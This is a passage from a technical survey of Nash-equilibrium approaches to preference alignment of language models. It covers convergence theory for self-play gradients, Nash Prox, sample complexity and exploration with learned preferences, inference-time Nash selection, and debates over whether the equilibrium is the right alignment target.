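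Earlier theory mostly assumed that these problems don't arise. Rosset and colleagues' theorem for DNO allows for finite data and a restricted class of policies, but it assumes that each iteration finds the global optimum of its loss and that the class contains the exact target policy. Tsai and colleagues point out that a neural network guarantees neither. The theorem's bound is also useful only if the data cover the relevant responses well. Tiapkin and colleagues analysed the gradient steps themselves in the 2026 version of *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

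### The self-play policy gradient

At each step the policy π writes two responses to a prompt, y and y′, and the preference model picks a winner. Let p be 1 if y wins and 0 otherwise. The parameters move in the direction

[∇ log π(y) − ∇ log π(y′)] · [ p − 1/2 − τ log(π(y)/μ(y)) + τ log(π(y′)/μ(y′)) ],

averaged over a batch. This is online IPO, already shown to be self-play in the regularised game, except that Tiapkin and colleagues clip the second bracket to a range from −M to M. Clipping prevents a response that is very rare under μ from causing a huge step, but it slightly biases the gradient.

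They measure progress by half the regularised duality gap, S(π), which equals τ times the KL divergence from π to its own regularised best response. The theorem assumes that moving the parameters by a distance δ changes the response probabilities by at most Gδ in total, so G measures the policy's sensitivity. The objective must also be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. Convexity gives way to a *Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality*:

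(length of the gradient)² ≥ 2m S(π).

The objective can have any shape, provided it has no flat spots away from the equilibrium. A larger m means a larger gradient for a given gap.

These assumptions are not enough, because the opponent moves. A short step with learning rate α and gradient g improves the policy against its old opponent by about α‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of g. Tiapkin and colleagues show that the opponent's movement can undo at most

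(αG/2) ‖g‖ √(2S(π)/τ)

of this. By the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, S(π) is at most ‖g‖²/(2m), so the fraction undone is at most G/(2√(τm)). The theorem requires

τm ≥ G²,

which ensures that at least half of the improvement survives. With exact gradients and α = 1/(2L), S(π) then shrinks by at least a fraction m/(4L) per step. If the network cannot represent the best responses exactly, the bound levels off at a floor.

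### How large τ must be

For a tabular policy, the inequality fails when a response's probability approaches zero, because the gradient for that response also approaches zero. Tiapkin and colleagues therefore add a correction after each step. It raises very small probabilities to a minimum value and subtracts the added probability from the response whose probability is highest relative to a chosen distribution. They prove that this correction never increases S(π). Standard language-model training does not include it.

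Even with it, the constants in the proof require a very large τ. For the three annotators, the threshold is about 13, at which training can change the odds between two responses by at most 8%, so the equilibrium is almost the reference policy. The threshold grows roughly with the square of the number of responses, N, and reaches about a million for a thousand responses. Much of this comes from a loose estimate of m. Using its true value at a uniform policy, about τ/N, would lower the threshold to √N, which is still about 32 for a thousand responses. The paper's experiments use a τ of 0.001 or 0.01.

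For general policies, the proof relies on the Fisher information, which measures the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change as the parameters move in a given direction. The threshold for τ is √2 H²/f, where H is the maximum length of ∇ log π(y) and f is the smallest Fisher information in any direction. Summed over all parameters, the Fisher information equals the average squared length of ∇ log π(y), which is at most H². Each parameter contributes at least f to this sum, so the threshold is at least √2 times the number of parameters.

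A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, does not meet the assumption. In an ordinary attention layer, doubling the query weights and halving the key weights leaves every output unchanged, so f is zero. Cai and colleagues write in their survey, citing Tiapkin and colleagues, that last-iterate convergence gives the final model the equilibrium's stability. No one has yet proved such convergence for a standard language model.

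### Below the threshold

Tiapkin and colleagues say it is unclear whether the condition is an artefact of their analysis or a requirement for stability, though similar tabular methods do not need it. They tested small τ on rock-paper-scissors, using τ = 0.01 and a reference policy of (11/18, 1/3, 1/18). Even with exact gradients, online IPO's gap sometimes rose during training. They conclude that this rules out a last-iterate theory for online IPO at small τ, and elsewhere in the paper they call similar behaviour a direct demonstration that the condition is necessary.

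The experiment does not support such a strong conclusion. The gaps for EGPO and their own stabilised method also rose at times, and a method can converge even if its gap sometimes rises, as happened in the exact proximal rounds for the three annotators.

Close to the equilibrium, the condition is in fact unnecessary if gradients are exact and steps are short. Suppose the network can represent the regularised equilibrium exactly. Displace its parameters slightly, and let s(y) be the resulting change in log π(y). Under the self-play gradient, the squared length of the displacement changes at a rate proportional to

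Σ π(y) s(y) [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2] π(y′) s(y′) − τ Σ π(y) s(y)²,

where the first sum runs over all pairs of responses. Swapping y and y′ reverses the sign of that sum, so it is zero. The second sum is positive for any displacement that changes the policy, so the displacement shrinks for every τ above zero.

A small τ makes the method more sensitive to the learning rate. The preference game still pushes the iterates sideways around the equilibrium, and large sideways steps move them away from it. When this rotation dominates, the largest stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to τ. The calculation does not cover behavior far from the equilibrium, where training normally starts.

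### Noisy comparisons and growing batches

With noisy comparisons, the theorem requires a learning rate that shrinks as 1/t and a batch size that grows in proportion to t. In ordinary stochastic gradient descent, a shrinking learning rate α is enough, because the noise adds an error of order α² while progress is of order α. In self-play, noise also moves the opponent, and the proof allows for an error of order α from that movement, so with a constant batch size the bound would level off however small α became.

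A sharper analysis might allow constant batch sizes, although Tiapkin and colleagues describe the growing batches as more than a technical artefact. Zero-mean noise shifts the opponent in random directions, so these shifts should cancel to first order, but the proof bounds only their size.

For a tabular policy with a single prompt, reducing S(π) to ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps and 1/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithms. For policies that handle many prompts and satisfy the Fisher condition, it takes on the order of 1/ε² steps and 1/ε⁴ comparisons. These rates are worse because of clipping. On some prompts, μ may give certain responses extremely small probabilities, so M has to grow as 1/√ε instead of log(1/ε). If such prompts are rare enough, the 1/ε and 1/ε² rates apply again.

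### A second penalty

To avoid the lower limit on τ, Tiapkin and colleagues turn to the proximal-point method. Training proceeds in rounds, and in each round the players also pay a penalty (1/η) KL(π, πₖ) for leaving the previous round's policy πₖ. The two penalties combine into one:

τ KL(π, μ) + (1/η) KL(π, πₖ) = (τ + 1/η) KL(π, μₖ) + a constant,

with μₖ(y) ∝ μ(y)^(ητ/(1+ητ)) πₖ(y)^(1/(1+ητ)).

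Each round is therefore a regularised game with a heavier penalty, anchored at a geometric mixture of the reference policy and the previous policy. The self-play policy gradient solves this game approximately. Unlike in COMAL, μ stays fixed, and the rounds lead to the regularised equilibrium for the original τ. At that equilibrium, the second penalty, towards the previous policy, vanishes because the policy has stopped moving. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* also stresses this kind of penalty, and conjectures that exponentially fast last-iterate convergence in general games requires a penalty towards the current policy.

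After k rounds,

KL(π\*, πₖ) ≤ (1 + ητ/2)^(−k) KL(π\*, μ) + 2e/τ²,

where e bounds the error in solving each round. A heavier second penalty makes the rounds easier to solve, but more of them are needed. If 1/η = τ, the anchor is an even mixture, the total penalty doubles, and the first term of the bound halves in about two rounds. If 1/η = 10τ, μ has a weight of only 1/11 in the anchor, the total penalty is eleven times τ, and halving takes about 14 rounds.

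With a suitable η, the method converges for any τ up to 1, and the numbers of steps and comparisons grow with 1/ε as before. But the omitted constants are enormous. For the three annotators at τ = 0.1, the second penalty used in the proof is about 4 × 10¹³, and the bound would take about 6 × 10¹⁴ rounds to halve. The theorem removes the restriction on τ in principle, but the second penalty it requires is too large to use.

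### Nash Prox

The practical version, *Nash Prox*, minimises the online IPO loss with the combined anchor in place of μ:

[ log(π(y)/π(y′)) − log(μₖ(y)/μₖ(y′)) − (p − 1/2)/(τ + 1/η) ]².

A target network, which is a moving average of the policy's parameters, replaces πₖ, as in the language-model version of Nash Mirror Prox. At step t, the target moves a fraction 1/(ct + 1) of the way towards the current parameters, so it changes more slowly over time.

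Tiapkin and colleagues first tested Nash Prox on a contextual bandit, where the learner sees a context and then picks one of a fixed set of actions. The context was a random 2 × 2 matrix that determined the preferences among 100 actions, and the policy was a small three-layer network. They set τ = 0.01 and 1/η = 0.1, tuned the learning rate of every baseline, and averaged over 25 random seeds. Nash Prox reached the smallest gap, ahead of online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, while online DPO diverged. A target that moved gradually did better than one that jumped to the current policy at fixed intervals, although the theorem is about the second kind.

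The language-model test used Gemma-3-4B, first fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with small adapters on about 80,000 prompts in batches of 32. A Gemma-2-2B preference model supplied the comparisons, and a separate, larger model, Gemma-3-27B, judged the results. The table shows how often the method in each row beat the model in each column.

| Method | Model before preference training | Online DPO | Online IPO |
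|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The reported margins of error for comparisons between methods are 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. They account only for the number of judgments, not for variation between training runs. The judge saw each pair of responses in both orders, and Tiapkin and colleagues discarded the roughly 40% of comparisons where its choice depended on the order.

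The same judge had also selected the settings for every method, so it was independent of the training preferences but not of the tuning. Nash Prox had an extra coefficient to tune, c, which gave it 27 combinations, compared with nine for each baseline. This wider search may explain some of its lead. Online DPO also beat online IPO, whereas Calandriello and colleagues found the opposite on summarisation, which suggests that gaps of a few points depend heavily on the task and the tuning.

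Online IPO did best with τ = 0.01, while Nash Prox did best with τ = 0.001 and a second penalty of 0.01 that pulled the policy towards its own recent past. The total penalties were almost equal, but ten elevenths of the Nash Prox total came from the second penalty. This fits the idea that a moving anchor can stabilise training without holding the policy near its starting point. The two methods also used different learning rates, so this is not a clean test.

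### Computing costs

Each Nash Prox run took about 11 hours on two A100 GPUs plus a third GPU for the preference model, roughly 33 GPU-hours in total. The baselines took about as long. The target network needs extra memory, but very little when training changes only small adapters.

Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD and EGPO out of the language-model test because they estimated that each configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours, roughly as much as their entire search over 27 Nash Prox settings. For Nash-MD, the bottleneck was sampling from the geometric mixture. This requires two model evaluations per token, which alone cannot explain a thirtyfold difference. A likely reason is that the fast text-generation software they used for their own runs normally samples from a single model. For EGPO, they attribute the high estimate to the available code, which repeatedly moves the optimiser's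 data out of GPU memory and back. Better software could reduce the compute needed for both, but until then, methods with some of the strongest guarantees in the tabular setting will remain compute-intensive to test on larger models.

Inner loops also require more computation, since reducing the leftover error takes more gradient steps, as Chen and colleagues note. But methods with an inner loop can generate a large batch of responses at once and train on it for a while. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lanchantin and colleagues in which updating the response-generating model only every few steps worked as well as updating it constantly. The inner loop may therefore matter less in practice than in theory.

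### Use in released models

The closest documented case in a commercial model is Cohere's Command A. Its technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes trying four preference-tuning methods for instruction-following: SLiC (which, like DPO, trains on recorded pairs), IPO, DPO and SRPO. SRPO did best across the evaluation tasks, and the developers chose an SRPO checkpoint for the final Instruct model. The report's account of instruction-following gives no scores for this comparison.

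*Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) introduces SRPO, which uses a different min-max game from the preference game. One policy writes an answer, and another sees it and tries to improve it. The first policy learns to write answers that leave little room for improvement. SRPO's main advantage is that its ideal solution does not depend on which policy generated the training data. In a test with three responses, skewing the data towards one response changed the policies that DPO and IPO learned but barely affected SRPO's.

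SRPO's game is sequential, like those studied in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), because the second player sees the first player's answer before moving. Its solution need not be a Nash equilibrium of the preference game. For the three annotators, an improver who sees the first answer can always choose the response that beats it two times in three. Every first answer then loses equally often, so nothing moves the first policy towards the uniform equilibrium. Cohere also trained on recorded pairs, so the opponent did not change during training as it does in self-play.

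There seems to be no public record of a commercial model trained with Nash-MD, SPPO, INPO or the later equilibrium-seeking methods, but companies disclose too little about their training to rule one out.

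## When the preferences must be learned from limited data (2024–2026)

The guarantees described so far assume that an algorithm can look up win rates. Zhou and colleagues' analysis of EGPO allows for noise, but it still assumes a fresh measurement for every response at every step. A developer usually has a limited number n of comparisons, fits a preference model P̂ to them and solves the game that P̂ defines. Even an exact solution of that game can be far from the equilibrium of people's actual preferences P.

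*Sample complexity* is the number of comparisons needed to reduce a policy's gap to a given ε. When developers collect comparisons during training, theorists often bound the *regret* instead. In this section, regret is the amount by which a best-responding opponent's payoff against each round's policy would exceed one half in the regularised game, summed over T rounds. If regret grows as √T, the average regret per round shrinks as 1/√T, and if it grows as log T, the average shrinks almost as fast as 1/T.

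*Coverage* describes whether the data contain the pairs that matter. If both responses come from the reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) of the running example, only one comparison in eight is between B and C. A model that is wrong only about that pair can therefore have a squared error on it eight times its average over the data. The coverage coefficient C is the largest such ratio over the pairs that matter.

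To confirm that π\* is an equilibrium, we need to know how it does against every possible opponent, but not how those opponents do against each other. The data therefore need *unilateral coverage*, which means pairs with one response from π\* and the other from any policy. Maximising a reward requires less, because the data only need to cover the best policy. Cui and Du showed in 2022 that learning equilibria of zero-sum games from fixed data requires unilateral coverage in the worst case.

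### A cautious learner and an explorer

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, gave the first analysis of the regularised game with learned preferences. With a fixed dataset, solving the game for the best-fitting P̂ rewards policies that exploit its mistakes. Their offline algorithm instead keeps every preference function that fits the data almost as well as the best one. It scores each policy by its result under the least favourable of these functions, against the strongest opponent, and picks the policy with the highest score. Theorists call this *pessimism*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best opponent's gain over one half is at most

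4 √(2C log(M/δ)/n),

where M is the number of candidate preference functions. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models. They cite an earlier training run in which the average ratio between the trained and starting models' probabilities exceeded e²⁵. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the 7B and 2B versions of the Gemma chat model. These figures probably overstate the problem, because C also depends on the candidate preference functions, and a model that generalises well can be accurate on pairs absent from its training data.

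Their online algorithm collects new comparisons in each round. The main policy is the equilibrium for the current P̂, and a second policy, the "enhancer", is the opponent about which the data leave the most uncertainty. The number of rounds depends on the *eluder coefficient*, which limits how often a model that fits all the earlier pairs can mispredict new ones. The total number of comparisons grows as 1/ε².

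Both algorithms assume a *minimax oracle*, a routine that solves the regularised game exactly for any preference function. The offline version must also search over all plausible preference functions at once. In their experiments, Ye and colleagues replaced the oracle with online IPO and the enhancer with the best of four responses from the main policy. After three rounds, a seven-billion-parameter Zephyr model beat one trained by IPO on fixed data in 78% of comparisons. Its AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 17.7%, against 9.4% for the model trained on fixed data. The online run used both fresh data and an enhancer, while the fixed-data run used neither, so the experiment does not isolate the value of exploring.

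### How the KL penalty squares the error

The 1/√n rate is usual for games without a penalty. Papers from 2026 improve it to 1/n by using the curvature that the penalty adds.

Let π̂ be the regularised equilibrium of the estimated game. Tiapkin and colleagues' measure S(π̂), half the regularised duality gap in the true game, equals τ times the KL divergence from π̂ to its true best response. These two policies have almost the same formula:

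π̂(y) ∝ μ(y) exp(P̂(y ≻ π̂)/τ), and the best response is ∝ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π̂)/τ).

Suppose P̂ misjudges every response's win rate against π̂ by at most e. The exponents then differ by at most e/τ, and Hoeffding's lemma bounds the KL divergence by (e/τ)²/2. Multiplying by τ gives

S(π̂) ≤ e²/(2τ).

The square comes from *strong convexity*, meaning the penalty curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The objective is therefore flat at its optimum, so a policy slightly off it loses only in proportion to the square of the distance.

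In the running example with τ = 0.1, suppose the estimated model gives B a 60% chance of beating C instead of the true 67%. The learned equilibrium is then (0.38, 0.21, 0.41), and the best opponent gains about 0.0012 against it in the true regularised game. Halving the estimation error reduces this gain to about 0.0003.

Without using the curvature, one can only prove S(π̂) ≤ e. The squared bound is smaller than this when e is below 2τ. Since e shrinks roughly as √(C/n), getting e below 2τ takes about C/(4τ²) comparisons, which is 25C at τ = 0.1 and 90,000C at τ = 1/600, the value used in the INPO experiments.

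Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, proved a bound of this form for any strongly convex penalty, so the faster rate is not peculiar to KL. They describe each response by a list of d features, φ(y), and assume that

P(y ≻ y′) = ℓ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y′)),

where ℓ is a known increasing function, such as σ, and Θ is an unknown matrix that changes sign when transposed. With two features, the expression in brackets can be φ₁(y)φ₂(y′) − φ₂(y)φ₁(y′). If the second feature is always 1, this is a difference of scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the features place A, B and C evenly around a circle, each response beats the next, as with the three annotators.

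If the learner always plays the equilibrium of its current estimate, its regret is at most of order

d⁴ (log T)²/(τ c) or d² √(T/c), whichever is smaller,

where c measures how well the available responses cover the feature directions. When d is large, Lee and colleagues suggest exploring first and then committing to one policy. The regret is then of order √(rT/τ)/c², where 2r is the maximum rank of Θ. This grows faster with T but avoids the factor d⁴.

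The error e in these arguments concerns opponents of the *learned* policy, which nobody knows when collecting a fixed dataset. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, replace it with the error E in win rates against the true equilibrium π\*. The cancellation that proved the regularised equilibrium unique works here too. Subtracting the fixed-point equations for π̂ and π\* gives

KL(π̂, π\*) + KL(π\*, π̂) = (1/τ) Σ (π̂(y) − π\*(y)) [P̂(y ≻ π\*) − P(y ≻ π\*)].

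Let D be the total difference in probabilities between the two policies. The left-hand side is at least D² by Pinsker's inequality, and the right-hand side is at most DE/τ, so D ≤ E/τ. Switching from opponents of π\* to opponents of π̂ therefore raises the error to at most E(1 + 1/τ), and

S(π̂) ≤ E² (1 + 1/τ)²/(2τ).

Least-squares fitting makes the average squared error on the data shrink as 1/n, and unilateral coverage carries this over to E². The theorem bounds the duality gap by a constant times

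(1/τ + 1/τ³) C log(M/δ)/n.

The algorithm fits the preferences and then solves the game without pessimism, a simple approach that Ye and colleagues had avoided. But the τ-dependent factor is about 1,000 at τ = 0.1 and a million at τ = 0.01. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the 1/n bound is tighter than the 1/√n bound only when n exceeds C/τ⁶, which is a million times C at τ = 0.1.

The result also does not need a minimax oracle. Mirror descent on the estimated game, with the shrinking step size from the Nash-MD theorem, adds an error of order 1/(τ√T) after T steps, and this guarantee holds for the last policy. The linear rate that Liu and colleagues proved for constant step sizes would make this error vanish faster, so the data are the main constraint.

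*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the 1/n rate to games with several moves. It describes the KL penalty as implicit pessimism, because a response that the reference policy almost never gives stays rare even if P̂ greatly overrates it. This protection weakens quickly as τ falls, because training can multiply the odds of a response by up to e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 but about 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

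### A response that self-play never tries

The same exponential also matters when the policy being trained supplies the data. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a game in which INPO needs a number of comparisons exponential in 1/τ. The game has three responses, a, b and c. People always prefer a to b and b to c, and they are evenly split between a and c. The reference policy gives a and c a probability of e^(−1/(4τ)) each and b the rest.

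At τ = 0.05, the reference policy is about (0.007, 0.987, 0.007), while the regularised equilibrium is about (0.77, 0.09, 0.14). Exact mirror descent would move towards a immediately, because it uses a's win rate whether or not a has been sampled. INPO samples both responses from its current policy, so nearly every pair is b against b. The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities, so such a pair contributes the same constant for every policy. The policy therefore stays where it is, and nearly every pair in the next batch is again b against b.

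A pair contains a or c with probability about 4e^(−1/(4τ)). The first such pair appears after about 37 draws on average at τ = 0.05, but after about 18 billion at τ = 0.01. Nan and colleagues prove that if INPO draws n pairs per round and 4n(T + 1) ≤ δe^(1/(4τ)), then with probability at least 1 − δ the policy's gap stays above a constant throughout, so regret grows in proportion to T.

For a fixed reference policy, the wait for the first a does not depend on τ. The reference policy in the example changes with τ, so the example does not show that lowering τ slows learning exponentially for a given model. A smaller τ does let rarer responses dominate the equilibrium, so failing to find them does more harm. The example also treats the three responses as unrelated. A neural network may do better, since training on common responses also changes the probability of similar rare ones.

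Xie and colleagues had found the same weakness in online DPO under the Bradley–Terry model. Their remedy, XPO, adds a term that lowers the probability of responses sampled from the reference policy, so the new policy samples others more often. In a game, the learner must find good responses and also the opponents that would beat its policy.

### Adding an explorer to self-play

Nan and colleagues propose *exploratory Nash preference optimization* (ENPO), which makes two changes to INPO. The first is an added term, similar to the one in supervised fine-tuning, that raises the probability of responses the previous policy has just produced. Unlike the XPO term, it discourages change by keeping each policy close to the last, which strengthens the KL penalty in the mirror-descent step.

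The second change is a separate explorer policy, which supplies one response in each new pair. To choose the explorer, ENPO searches for an alternative to the current policy that the data do not yet rule out, and for a sampling policy under which the alternative and the current policy would differ most. In the hard example, comparisons of b with b leave the odds between a and b undetermined, so ENPO chooses an explorer that often produces a or c. It then estimates each collected response's win rate against the current policy and fits the mirror-descent step to these estimates.

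The resulting regret bound grows as √T/τ², apart from logarithms and a measure of the policy class's complexity, and no longer contains an exponential. ENPO needs neither a minimax oracle nor a separate preference model, but it must search the policy class for the policy that explores best, which is hard when the policies are language models.

ENPO still needs an enormous number of comparisons. It re-estimates the win rate of every stored response in each round, which takes about t³ comparisons in round t and T⁴/4 over T rounds. Reducing the average shortfall to ε takes about 1/(τ⁴ε²) rounds, so the total number of comparisons grows as 1/(τ¹⁶ε⁸). At τ = 0.01, τ⁻¹⁶ is 10³², while the exponential in INPO's lower bound, e²⁵, is only 7 × 10¹⁰. Even if ε and the constants are ignored, τ⁻¹⁶ is smaller than the exponential only when τ is below about 0.003. Nan and colleagues did not try to optimise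 the batch size, and they expect that better sampling could reduce it.

A variant called BENPO has a regret bound of order log(T)/τ, again multiplied by a complexity measure. It uses the preference model and the minimax oracle again. For each prompt, it searches for the most uncertain response, whereas the enhancer of Ye and colleagues is a whole policy. Nan and colleagues write that earlier logarithmic bounds for general preference models, including Lee and colleagues', still contain a factor exponential in 1/τ under the KL penalty.

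DENPO, the version for language models, replaces the search for an explorer with an approximation that takes less compute. It was tested by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three iterations on 20,000 prompts each, with three runs per setting. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, and win rates on Arena-Hard. Before this training, the model scored 28.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.4% on Arena-Hard.

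| η | τ | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 133 | 0.0025 | 45.8% | 44.3% | 50.8% | 50.7% |
| 267 | 0.0025 | 44.2% | 45.5% | 48.6% | 53.1% |
| 533 | 0.00125 | 39.6% | 47.5% | 38.7% | 51.4% |
| 1,067 | 0.000625 | 26.8% | 47.9% | 17.7% | 55.1% |

At the default step size, in the first row, INPO does as well as DENPO or slightly better. The methods differ greatly only with long steps, which ruin INPO's performance and seem to improve DENPO's. With each method at its best setting, DENPO leads by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, with standard deviations between runs of up to 2.2 points. The fine-tuning term alone could explain why DENPO tolerates long steps, and this comparison does not separate its effect from the explorer's. The feedback came from a reward model, so the preferences contained no cycles.

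### Solving a small game for each prompt

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and solve a game each time it answers. Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026), in *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, draw N responses from the reference policy and ask a preference model to compare every pair. Their *Best-of-Nash* method then finds the probabilities π(1), …, π(N) that maximise v subject to

Σⱼ π(j) P̂(yⱼ ≻ yᵢ) ≥ v for every i.

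This is a linear program, and its solution is the equilibrium distribution over the N candidates. The system draws its answer from that distribution. For N = 64, each prompt requires 2,016 comparisons.

The alternative, *Nash Mirror Descent*, runs an optimistic form of mirror descent on the same table and returns the average of its policies. Averaging takes almost no compute because each policy is a list of N numbers. Each mirror-descent step takes time of order N², compared with N^3.5 for solving the linear program. In the experiments, the running time of Nash Mirror Descent barely increased as N grew.

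Let ε now be the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy, and let C be the largest average of π(y)/μ(y) under any policy π. If N is at least 4C log(2/ε), the duality gap in the original game is at most 3εC for Best-of-Nash and 5εC for Nash Mirror Descent. Because there is no KL penalty, these bounds grow linearly with ε rather than quadratically.

Hosseini and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee a gap below εC/(2√2). In their construction, one response narrowly beats all the others under the preference model, but a second response may in fact beat it. With K equally likely responses, a mistake about one pair barely affects the average error, yet it determines which response is best. The corresponding bound for reward models grows only with the square root of coverage and depends on the coverage of only one policy.

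C equals one divided by the smallest probability of any response under μ. In the running example C is 4, so with a preference-model error of 0.02, the theorem requires 74 samples and guarantees a gap of at most 0.24. For text, C is at least the number of possible responses, and the theorem requires more samples than that, so the guarantee does not apply to long answers when N = 64. Neither method can produce a good response that is missing from its sample, and ENPO tries to solve this problem by training.

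In the experiments, N was 64, the base model was an eight-billion-parameter Llama, and an LLM judge compared each answer with a reference answer from the dataset. Draws counted as half a win. "Highest average" means picking the response with the highest average win rate against the other candidates.

| Dataset | One sample | Highest average | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
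| TL;DR | 62.9% | 72.5% | 73.5% | 73.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 44.1% | 67.9% | 68.8% | 67.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 23.9% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 46.7% |

Choosing among 64 responses helps a great deal, but the rule for choosing matters little, although each dataset contributed only 100 prompts, too few to resolve differences of one to three points. Looking for the reason, Hosseini and colleagues found that one response beat every other in 73.8% of the samples of 64, and in those cases the equilibrium picks that response. The remaining 26% had no such winner. These percentages reflect the preference model's judgments, not people's.

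In a separate test on HelpSteer2 with 128 samples, Best-of-Nash won 68% of comparisons, while picking the response with the highest Bradley–Terry score won 64%. Both selectors used the same backbone and training pairs. Hosseini and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model with Nash-MD for one epoch, which raised its win rate from 34.2% to 41.5%. Best-of-Nash reached 50.5% on the model before fine-tuning, using the same preference model. But Best-of-Nash generates and compares 64 responses per prompt, whereas the fine-tuned model generates one.

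## Is the equilibrium the right target? (2023–2026)

Every method described so far, whether it trains a model or chooses among its answers, aims at an equilibrium of the preference game or of its regularised version. Fast convergence is useful only if the equilibrium policy serves people well. Supporters argue that the equilibrium handles disagreement better than a score does. Critics object that it doesn't account for how strongly people feel, that it protects against opponents the policy will never face, and that real preferences may rarely be cyclic enough to need it.

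### Three types of annotator

Munos and colleagues argued for the equilibrium using an example with three responses and three types of people. Type 1 prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 prefers y₃ to y₂. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. Then y₂ beats y₁ with probability 2/3 − ε/2, while y₁ beats y₃ and y₃ beats y₂, each with probability 2/3 + ε/4.

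If annotators see all pairs equally often, a reward model ranks responses by their average win rate. This is 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and exactly 1/2 for y₃. A policy that maximises the reward therefore always gives y₁ when ε is slightly above zero and always gives y₂ when it is slightly below. In a three-way cycle, each response's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so the equilibrium is

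(1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 + ε/2, 1/3 − ε),

which moves smoothly through (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

This contrast does not always hold. The reward-based policy jumps only without a KL penalty. For small ε the fitted scores are about ε, −ε and 0, so with τ = 0.1, ε = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, y₁ is only 1.2 times as likely as y₂. The equilibrium moves smoothly only because the preferences form a cycle. With two responses it also jumps, from always A to always B, when support for A falls from 50.1% to 49.9%.

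Munos and colleagues also consider the equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of preferences, since it gives near-equal probability to three responses, one for each type. But the equilibrium does not represent groups in proportion to their size. The probability of y₃ equals type 1's share of the population, even though type 1 has no opinion about y₃. If type 1 shrinks, the response it prefers, y₂, becomes more common.

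### Majorities and a divisive colour

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes maximal lotteries as the goal of alignment. It cites a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that no other probabilistic voting rule satisfies a version of Arrow's conditions, which are fairness requirements that no deterministic rule can meet all at once. It also shows that training on forced choices still leads to the maximal lottery if indifferent annotators pick at random.

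Their main example has five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. Three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the others 60% of the time, so it is the equilibrium. Red has a higher average win rate than blue because everyone prefers red to green, so a reward model puts red first. Without green, which nobody ranks first, the reward model would choose blue.

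Maura-Rivero and colleagues confirmed this by training copies of Gemma 2 2B on 2,048 simulated comparisons. Standard PPO training produced red almost every time, while SPO, the self-play method, produced blue. With cyclic preferences, SPO produced each colour about a third of the time and PPO settled on one. Each response was a single word, so the experiment mainly confirms the algebra.

The example can also be used to argue against the equilibrium. Blue is the last choice of two people in five, while red is everyone's first or second choice. In a more extreme case with eleven responses, 51% of people rank response A first and B second, and the other 49% rank B first and A last. The equilibrium always gives A, which beats every other response 51% of the time. B loses narrowly to A but wins 95% of its comparisons on average. Requiring at least half the votes against every other response rules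 out B, even though everyone ranks it first or second.

This is one way to state precisely the objection in Takuya Koriyama and Tengyuan Liang's *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* that the equilibrium is intrinsically more pessimistic than a reward-based target. Users do not normally compare a model's answer with the one answer most likely to beat it.

### Strength of preference

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) offers one reply to the charge of pessimism. It gives every user a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response y and assumes the user prefers y to y′ with probability σ(s(u(y) − u(y′))). The constant s, which the paper writes as β, measures how reliably choices follow utilities. The *distortion* of a training method is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst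 case over populations.

For the equilibrium, the distortion is

D(s) = (s/2) (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

which is close to s/2 for large s. At s = 5, the equilibrium is therefore certain to achieve at least 39% of the best average utility.

The proof needs only one property of the equilibrium. For utilities between 0 and 1, the S-shaped curve σ lies below a simple linear bound:

σ(s(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ s(u/4 − ℓv), with ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s.

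Let π\* be the equilibrium, let U be average utility, and let the opponent be the policy with the highest U, called "best". Since π\* wins at least half the time, averaging the bound over users and responses shows that U(π\*)/4 − ℓ U(best) cannot be negative. So U(best)/U(π\*) is at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals D(s). The argument works even though nobody can identify the best policy from comparisons alone, because the equilibrium's guarantee holds against every opponent.

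No method can do better if each person supplies only one comparison. In an example with s = 5, 20% of people give one response a utility of 1 and all others 0, while the remaining 80% give that response 0 and all others 0.1. Every pair then splits almost exactly 50–50, so the comparisons don't show that the first response has about 2.5 times the average utility of any other.

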